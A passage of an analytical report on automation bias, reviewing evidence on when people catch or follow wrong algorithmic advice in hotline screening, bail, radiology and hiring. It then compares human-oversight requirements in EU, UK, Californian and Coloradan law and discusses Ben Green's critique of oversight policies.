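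The trial is therefore compatible with the experiment on wrong suggestions. Radiologists could follow most of an AI's mistakes and still find more cancers overall, if the AI is right often enough and flags tumours they would have missed. Patients care about the detection rate, but a higher rate isn't evidence that human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

### Recruiters and biased recommendations

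Employers see how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they reject would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied firms that used a job test to rate applicants for low-skilled service work. Managers could override the test by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Those who did so more often ended up with worse hires, judged mainly by how long they stayed. This suggests that managers were not generally overriding the test because they had noticed something it missed.

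This resembles the result for bail judges, but its weakness is that length of employment is only part of what a manager wants. A manager might knowingly hire a talented person who will leave within a year, which would count as a mistake in the study.

Language models can now recommend applicants too, and their recommendations may be biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates of different races for a range of jobs. With no AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, and under the most severe bias they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

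The participants had little chance of catching the bias one decision at a time. If two candidates are equally good, recommending either is reasonable, so the bias appears only when someone counts recommendations across many vacancies. Similarly, staff at the Allegheny hotline couldn't tell from any single referral that two thirds of the flags had disappeared. An employer therefore can't rely on individual recruiters, even careful ones, to notice a biased system.

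The experiment used online participants who would never work with the people they chose. Professional recruiters might know the job better and resist wrong advice more often. But they also have more applications to read, which could make them more tempted to accept the algorithm's advice.

### Civil servants and the unemployed

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and had to choose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Those who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert.

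The researchers describe this as a lack of automation bias, but they define the term more narrowly than this report does. Their test shows that people gave advice no extra weight when it was labeled "algorithm". It doesn't show that people rejected wrong advice, because they may have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much, and to the same degree.

In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it was about a teacher from an ethnic minority. Such selective use would make overrides unfair even if the advice were neutral. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they may have been unusually careful because they took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority's algorithm wrongly singled out many families for suspected childcare-benefit fraud.

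In some real offices, officials hardly ever override the computer. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could change the category the computer assigned. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), clerks changed the category in fewer than one in 100 cases. Likely reasons included a lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a superior.

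Such rare overrides could have corrected almost none of the computer's mistakes, unless it made very few. If the category was wrong for even 10% of people, overrides would have left at least nine in ten of those mistakes in place. But the rate measures only adherence, so it doesn't show that clerks believed the results. They could also have changed a category without recording an override, by entering different answers. An Allegheny worker did something similar by leaving out allegations that might have raised a score unfairly.

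### The average across 106 experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

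When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's own. The break-even ratio explains much of this difference, because the more accurate the advice is, the better a person has to be at spotting mistakes for overrides to help. The losses were also concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as all screening work does. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

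The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than is available now. As AI improves, human overrides will presumably do harm on average in more tasks. Most of the experiments were also short and gave participants little reason to learn how the system failed, so they are weaker evidence about people who work with one tool for years, although most of the bail judges did badly despite years of practice.

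### Why some settings make wrong advice easier to catch

| Setting | What the person knows that the algorithm doesn't | Feedback | Time | Who judges first | Is there a right answer at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | What the caller said | Rare | 30 to 60 minutes for a typical referral | Worker rates risk, then sees the score | For errors in the records, but not for the child's future |
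| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | Details of the charge, officer's concerns | Only about people released | Hearing of under five minutes | Judge sees the advice with the case report | No |
| Swedish mammography | Little beyond the image and patient's history | Biopsies, and cancers found later | Short reading of each image | AI decides how many people will read the image | Usually |
| Hiring with a job test | Impressions from an interview | Only about people hired | Varies | Varies | No |
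| Polish job centres | What the applicant said beyond the set questions | Whether the person found work | Too little, by clerks' accounts | Clerk interviews, then the computer decides | No |

The usual argument for overrides is that people have information the algorithm lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges should be allowed to depart from a recommendation when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. All the settings in the table fit this argument to some degree, but the extra information helped only the people who could tell which parts of it mattered. The same bail report that helped a few judges beat the algorithm misled most of the others.

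The hotline workers seem to have done better than the bail judges, but the two groups faced different kinds of wrong advice. Allegheny's software had miscalculated scores, and workers could look at the records it had missed. The bail scores were calculated correctly, as far as anyone knows, and the judges were trying to improve on a forecast. A person may be good at noticing that three earlier referrals are missing but bad at predicting which of two families will be in trouble next year. The bail judges might also have caught miscalculated scores, but nobody has tested this.

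The mammography experiment shows that having a right answer at the time is not enough either. The suggestion can change how a radiologist sees a faint shadow, so a wrong reading isn't obvious in the way a missing record is once someone finds it. People seem to need a way to check the advice without relying on their own uncertain judgment.

Feedback should help people learn when to override advice, but in most of these jobs they learn about only one kind of mistake. A judge can find out that a released defendant committed a crime, but never that a detained one would have caused no trouble. Judges therefore learn only about their mistakes of leniency, which could explain why one shocking case made the weaker judges stricter. Radiologists get more balanced feedback, since a biopsy can show that an alarm was false and a later diagnosis can reveal a cancer they missed. However, they learn from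 the later diagnosis only if the hospital tells them about it.

The effects of time, and of whether the person or the computer judges first, are harder to assess from these studies because so much else differs between them. The Polish clerks spoke to the applicant before the computer gave its answer, and hotline workers likewise form a view before they see the score, yet the clerks almost never overrode the computer. Forming an opinion first evidently does little if the person has no time to defend it. In Sweden the AI gave its score first and the results were good, probably because a low score did not close the case. A radiologist who disagreed with the AI could report the cancer without a supervisor's permission.

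## Which features of the tool and the workplace change how people treat advice?

Courts, clinics and job centres differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which differences matter. Experiments are better at this because researchers can change one feature and keep the rest the same.

A feature can make people agree with advice more often or less often in general, which reduces one kind of mistake and adds to the other. It is more useful, and harder, to help people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a feature raises people's accuracy by *g* percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the advice is right. With *p* as the share of advice that is right, and both mistakes equally bad:

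- change in overall accuracy = (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*
- the feature helps if *p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

A feature that makes people more sceptical of advice can improve their decisions when the algorithm is poor and worsen them when it is good. If the feature doesn't worsen decisions when the advice is right, it helps with both kinds of algorithm.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded its own choice before seeing a recommendation drafted by GPT-4, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

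When the recommendation was wrong, the teachers who judged first gave the right plan and reason 54% of the time, compared with 37% for those who saw the recommendation first. They copied the wrong recommendation in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other group. When the recommendation was right, the two groups did about equally well (65% and 66%).

If judging first gains 16 points when the advice is wrong and loses one point when it is right, it would help unless the advice was right more than 94% of the time. But the loss is uncertain, and Yan's confidence interval allows for a loss of about 12 points, which would lower that limit to 57%.

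An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged three criminal cases from witness statements. In the third case, a fictitious AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right. After they saw it and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that saw the assessment first.

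The order seems to matter less among doctors. In a randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they got the AI's opinion first and 82% when they got it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those without AI scored 75%.

Judging a case before seeing the advice may work partly by making people harder to persuade, whether the advice is right or wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

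*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, shows that people can hold firmly to a first answer. In 31 cases, participants had chosen the right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared, and they abandoned it in only two. In another 26 cases, they had chosen the wrong answer before seeing any advice, so the advice did not cause most of their mistakes.

The field evidence is only suggestive. Douglas County's hotline teams discussed each referral before opening the score, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. In Catalonia, a tool called RisCanvi first assesses a prisoner's risk, then an official confirms or changes the assessment. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. Seeing the tool's assessment first may contribute to the low rate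 of disagreement, but so might a lack of time or a fear of blame.

### Steps that force people to think

Cognitive forcing, which means adding steps that interrupt quick agreement, owes much to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first.

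These steps reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. On meals where the suggestion was wrong, people who faced the extra steps chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. People with no AI still did better on the same meals, choosing correctly 49% of the time.

Across all meals, however, the extra steps made no significant difference to accuracy (57% with them, 56% without). These figures imply that when the AI was right, people who faced the steps were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the others. By this rough calculation, the steps help only if the advice is right less than about 79% of the time. With advice that is right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about four points.

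Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance in the experiments they reviewed. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent, and none of the three forcing steps tested reduced the influence of biased advice. The steps did worst among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

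Allegheny County required workers to write a justification only when they overrode the tool, so the requirement is a poor field test of forced reflection.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation might reveal a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 308 Americans, who answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model that was right half the time. The model's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

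| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the difference. (The high agreement with wrong answers partly reflects the choice of questions, which most people got wrong without help.)

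Explanations seem to have made people less inclined to check answers. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71% of participants who saw no explanation wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw one. Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people reject wrong answers. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. One contradictory explanation wrongly stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that showed otherwise.

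Providing sources helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open a source. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those a language model supplies.

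If people kept behaving the same way, sources alone would work better than explanations alone only while the model was right less than about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations alone would work better, because people would gain more from agreeing with right answers than they would lose by accepting wrong ones.

Specialists might make better use of explanations. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI, while others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the list followed 63 to 80% of wrong first choices, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Those who saw a single diagnosis followed 25 to 31% of wrong advice, and those who saw the reasoning followed 30%.

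The reasoning group also followed correct advice most often (91 to 94% of the time). It was 12 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, while the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

This is weaker evidence for step-by-step reasoning than it seems, because GPT-4 was also more accurate when it gave its reasoning. It was right in 80% of cases with reasoning, 75% with a single diagnosis, and 65% with a list, counting only the first choice. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. This check leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, but the advantage in the original comparison could have come from either better explanations or better advice.

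Whether an explanation helps probably depends on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested tasks where checking is easier, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers, and full explanations reduced this further.

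This suggests that telling hotline staff a family is high-risk "because of its history" would probably make them agree with the score more often, whether or not it was right. A list of the earlier referrals the model counted, with links to the records, would work more like a set of sources.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

Some language models express doubt in words such as "I'm not sure, but...". *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which this made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes the same approach as reducing reliance on the model's answers in general, so people may also reject more right answers.

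The same error rate can also have different effects depending on how it is presented. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found that, in a medical setting, telling people how often the AI was wrong protected them from its biased advice better than telling them how often it was right. Such a warning can make people more careful, but it doesn't tell them which cases to be careful about.

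A confidence level for each case could help people spot wrong advice, if it were lower when the advice was wrong. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the AI's confidence with an explanation and showing the explanation alone. Raees and Papangelis also list displays of uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Lahore University of Management Sciences has registered a trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, that will show doctors the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. It was recruiting 50 participants in March 2026.

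Confidence displays would not catch every kind of mistake. During the software fault, the AFST treated missing records as real zeros, so a confidence level based on the same data would probably have given no warning. Displays can also go unused, as the predicted removal rates on Douglas County's screens did.

### Seeing mistakes and adjusting the output

Seeing an algorithm err causes algorithm aversion, according to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). This aversion makes people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice. *Bias in the Loop* also cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

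Hotline workers rarely learn how a case turned out, so they mostly judge the tool by whether its scores look odd. A correct but surprising score could therefore lower their trust as much as a real mistake, and a wrong score that fits their expectations would not lower it.

Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecast if they could adjust it, even slightly. Letting people adjust the tool's advice should therefore make them less likely to reject it when it is correct. Allowing only small adjustments limits the damage a person can do, but it also prevents them from correcting a large error, such as a score of 4 that should have been 17. Screening ends in a yes-or-no decision, so a worker can't choose a value between their own judgment and the tool's, as a forecaster can.

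### Time pressure and rare mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. People in a hurry probably follow more advice, both good and bad. An Allegheny screener also described relying on the score more when rushed, though no hotline has randomly varied workload.

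How often the advice is wrong may matter as much as how much time people have to find the mistakes. The advice was wrong half the time in Yan's experiment, a third of the time in those by Agudo and colleagues, and a quarter of the time in the meal experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying results from the mammography experiment directly to practice, partly because of the experiment's high error rate.

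Over-reliance could be worse in practice than in these experiments if people become less watchful when mistakes are rare. None of the experiments varied the error rate, so they can't show how much less watchful people become as the advice improves.

### Experience and training

Experienced people seem better at resisting wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on written breast-imaging cases and found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower for those at the higher of two training levels. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small, but the mammography experiment with practising radiologists found a difference in the same direction.

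Doctors can still give good advice too little weight. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 37% of the time without AI and 58% of the time with it. GPT-5 alone did so 77% of the time. The AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a right answer, so under-reliance was the bigger problem.

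People can also become less thorough when a system does part of the work. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that experts labelling text typically accepted 17% of wrong labels, but took less initiative in adding labels the system had missed. One expert accepted 58% of wrong labels, so an average can hide a reviewer who misses most errors.

General training in AI does not prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

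The doctors who saw the planted errors gave the right diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the first group was right about 62% of the time on the altered ones. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and sceptics were more accurate and spotted more errors. This isn't enough reason for an agency to hire only sceptics, because they might reject too much good advice from a better tool.

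### Accountability and group decisions

Making people care more about accuracy helps only sometimes. Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from bonuses for good performance. But *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when it was more worthwhile to check the advice.

How people treat advice also depends on what they have to explain. Workers who must explain every bad outcome have a reason to check the advice whether or not they follow it, but if only overrides need an explanation, following the advice is safer for them. The bail judges who became more likely to follow detention advice just before elections were probably protecting themselves.

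Raees and Papangelis found that a second opinion improved reliance in some experiments. A group discussion is different, because everyone may have seen the same score and the first person to speak can sway the rest. The Colorado trial showed that teams did better with a score than without one, but it did not compare teams with individuals. An agency could test whether a second opinion helps by randomly sending some referrals to a second worker who sees neither the score nor the first worker's decision.

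### Defaults and approval rules

The wording of advice alone can change decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. Biased recommendations to call the police influenced their decisions, but flags that only described a risk of violence did not.

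Advice can change people's decisions without improving them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), advice to avoid a good treatment plan cut the share of participants who chose that plan from 15.5% to 4.1%. Good advice shifted their choices by a similar amount.

A default or approval rule goes further by making it more costly to disagree. Let *q* be the chance, in a worker's view, that a flagged family needs an investigation. As before, *M* is the cost of missed harm and *N* the cost of a needless investigation. Let *c* be the cost to the worker of overriding the flag, such as paperwork or a supervisor's disapproval. The worker will screen the referral out if:

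- *qM* + *c* < (1 − *q*)*N*, or *q* < (*N* − *c*)/(*M* + *N*)

Suppose missed harm is four times as bad as a needless investigation. If overriding the tool has no downside in itself, the worker closes flagged referrals when *q* is below 20%. If an override is half as bad for the worker as a needless investigation, the threshold falls to 10%.

If 100 flagged families each have a 15% chance of needing an investigation, a worker without the rule closes all 100 referrals and misses the 15 families that need investigating. With the rule, the agency investigates all 100, 85 of them needlessly. The rule replaces errors of omission with errors of commission without giving the worker any more information about the families.

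The rule can still be worthwhile if workers underestimate the risk or if the flag captures something they overlook. It may also raise the average quality of overrides because workers will drop the overrides they are least sure about, and an agency could mistake this improvement for better judgment.

Beck and colleagues directly tested a similar burden on disagreeing with the AI. They randomly required some participants to correct any error they flagged, which took more work than accepting the AI's figure. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The extra steps in the meal experiment had the opposite effect because people faced them even before agreeing with the AI.

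Allegheny's mandatory flag made screening out harder in this way, and after the tool's launch workers investigated more of the referrals that merited a flag. The few wrong flags also seem to have led to needless investigations. The later low-risk protocol instead recommends screening out, which could lead workers to miss children in danger.

A default can have little effect on decisions, as it did in Kentucky. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), following the default in every case would have raised the pretrial release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, and the median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Albright estimated a larger rise, 15 points, in decisions without money bail. The two figures are compatible because some defendants who would previously have been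 given money bail would have paid it and gone free anyway.

A default may fail when following it feels riskier than overriding it. A Kentucky judge may have found it safer to demand money bail, even with official advice to justify not demanding it. In Allegheny, following the flag was the safer choice for the worker, which may help explain why the flag had more influence.

The table compares the likely effects of each feature. Only sources and explanations that people can easily check show clear signs of reducing both kinds of mistake.

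| Feature | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Less in one experiment, little change in another | Possibly more | Less agreement, perhaps with better judgment |
| Steps that force reflection | Less in some experiments | Probably slightly more | Less agreement, with some better judgment |
| Explanations that are hard to check | More | Less | More agreement |
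| Sources, or explanations that are easy to check | Less | Less with sources | Helps people tell right from wrong |
| List of possible diagnoses instead of one | More | Slightly more | Makes it harder to tell right from wrong |
| Warnings about errors or uncertainty | Less in some experiments | Possibly more | Less agreement |
| Seeing the algorithm make mistakes | Less | More | Less agreement |
| Being allowed to adjust the output | Probably more | Less | More agreement |
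| Time pressure | Probably more | Probably less | More agreement |
| Mistakes that are rare | Probably more | Probably less | Untested in these experiments |
| More professional experience | Less | Still common | Some help in spotting wrong advice |
| General training in AI | Still common | Not measured | Unknown |
| Bonuses for accuracy | No consistent change | No consistent change | None found |
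| Having to answer for overrides | Probably more | Probably less | More agreement |
| Second opinion | Less in some experiments | Unclear | May help people tell right from wrong |
| Approval needed to screen out flagged cases | More errors of commission | Fewer correct flags overridden | More agreement with flags |

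## What do laws on human oversight require, and what would make oversight work?

Laws on automated decisions often require a person to take part. Newer rules describe what that person must know and have the power to do, but none of the main rules sets a minimum for how much wrong advice the person must catch. A trained reviewer with full authority and access to the records could satisfy them all and still, like Tom in the earlier example, do no better than chance at choosing which advice to override.

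### Scores that someone else relies on

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company could pay someone to click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends.

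The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. On a narrow reading, SCHUFA decided nothing and the bank did not decide automatically, so Article 22 applied to neither. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reason: a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also read Article 22 as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

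The same reasoning could apply to the Polish job centres, where clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of the categories the computer assigned. It would be harder to apply to a hotline like Allegheny's, where workers overrode about a third of the correct flags.

But "in almost all cases" describes how often staff follow the advice. By that measure, a loan officer who studies every file and agrees with an accurate score 97% of the time looks the same as one who never opens a file. An agency that feared this test might push its staff to override the advice more often, which would probably make decisions worse if the advice were accurate.

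### A duty to know about automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. Under *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

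These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. It is less clear whether screening at a child-protection hotline would count as high-risk.

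Awareness of over-reliance is a weak safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors. Article 14 also does not mention under-reliance, so a provider could warn radiologists about trusting an AI too much when their bigger problem was giving it too little weight.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, although the agency using the tool controls the workload, the paperwork and the consequences of disagreeing with it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division of responsibility asymmetric. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective.

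Article 14 is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though lawmakers can waive this for police and border control.

### What counts as meaningful involvement?

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, replacing a general ban on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says that a person must be involved in every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). It also says that organisations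 should record what the person did.

One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. But if the clock were wrong, the manager would be reviewing wrong data. Workers in Allegheny could do better during the software fault because they had records that did not come from the scoring software.

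California's rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). National Law Review describes the state's test for human involvement. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is due to take effect the same day unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

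| What the rule asks for | EU Article 14 | UK draft guidance | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding of the tool | Capacities and limitations | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output | Intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors |
| Other evidence | Not specified | Data and factors behind the decision | Any other relevant information | Relevant primary evidence that is available |
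| Guard against over-reliance | Awareness of automation bias | More than a token gesture | Analysis of the output | No defaulting to the output |
| Minimum share of errors caught | None | None | None | None |

Colorado's definition is the most demanding of the four. Allegheny's hotline, which is outside the state, would have difficulty meeting it because the AFST does not show workers the main factors behind a score and its high-risk protocol makes "screen in" the default.

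Colorado attaches a narrower right to this definition. People can request a human review only after a decision that denies them something or gives them worse terms, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It is unclear whether the law applies to Colorado's own county hotlines, because it covers "essential government services" and families usually want to avoid an investigation. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights.

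New York's original law would have required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems for certain functions. According to Byte Back, amendments signed in February 2025 removed that duty and required the state to keep an inventory of its agencies' AI systems, including those that influence child-welfare decisions. Another law, signed that December, is intended to make government bodies disclose more about their use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025).

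In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations do not apply the duty consistently, even where it exists.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches fail for the same reasons:

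1. Governments make a controversial algorithm acceptable by promising that a person will oversee it.
2. The promise protects people only if the overseer can recognise wrong advice and give proper weight to what the algorithm leaves out.
3. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and pay more attention to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Training and explanations do not solve the problem.
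4. The promise therefore reassures the public without removing the danger, and agencies adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
5. When something goes wrong, the overseer takes the blame instead of the people who chose the tool.

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a risk score, at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it changes no decisions, and needs a better safeguard than discretion if it does.

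His example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green also points out that oversight can be harder than the original job. Agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes.

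### Does the hotline evidence support him?

Green's claim about people's ability to oversee algorithms is too broad for hotline screening. Allegheny's workers made sensible decisions despite miscalculated scores, an exception he briefly acknowledges. In the Colorado trial, hospitals recorded less harm to children when teams saw scores they were free to ignore. His claim fits better when people must judge correctly calculated forecasts. Most of the bail judges could not tell which of these to override, and no hotline study shows that screeners can.

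The evidence supports Green's point about false reassurance, though it reflects better on the workers than his argument does. He quotes a 2019 Allegheny document's claim that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers used their own discretion. Their discretion probably did protect some families from the software fault, but it did not fix the fault, which hid most of the mandatory flags for months. The workers may even have made the fault harder to notice, because their good judgment left fewer bad decisions to draw attention to it.

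His point about blame has less support. Allegheny County described a programming mistake and did not accuse screeners of missing it. But workers had to justify overrides in writing, and some followed high scores against their own judgment to avoid criticism. A worker who did so could still be held responsible for a needless investigation.

### Making the agency prove it

Green wants to keep people in these decisions, but he wants the agency to show that their oversight works before it adopts the tool. The agency would first explain in a written report why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate they were. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People would still make the decisions that need a lot of discretion, and they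 would use an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

The agency would then test how people use the tool, first in laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals. It would keep monitoring the professionals after launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the report. Green models the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

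One objection to Green's rule is that laboratory tests may not predict what happens at a hotline, because volunteers who read short summaries cannot question a caller or consult colleagues. The best evidence of a benefit to children came from a trial on real referrals, which a strict reading of the rule would have delayed until the laboratory results looked good. A sensible compromise is to let an agency that has passed basic tests use the tool for a random half of families for a fixed period, and let it continue only if the results justify it.

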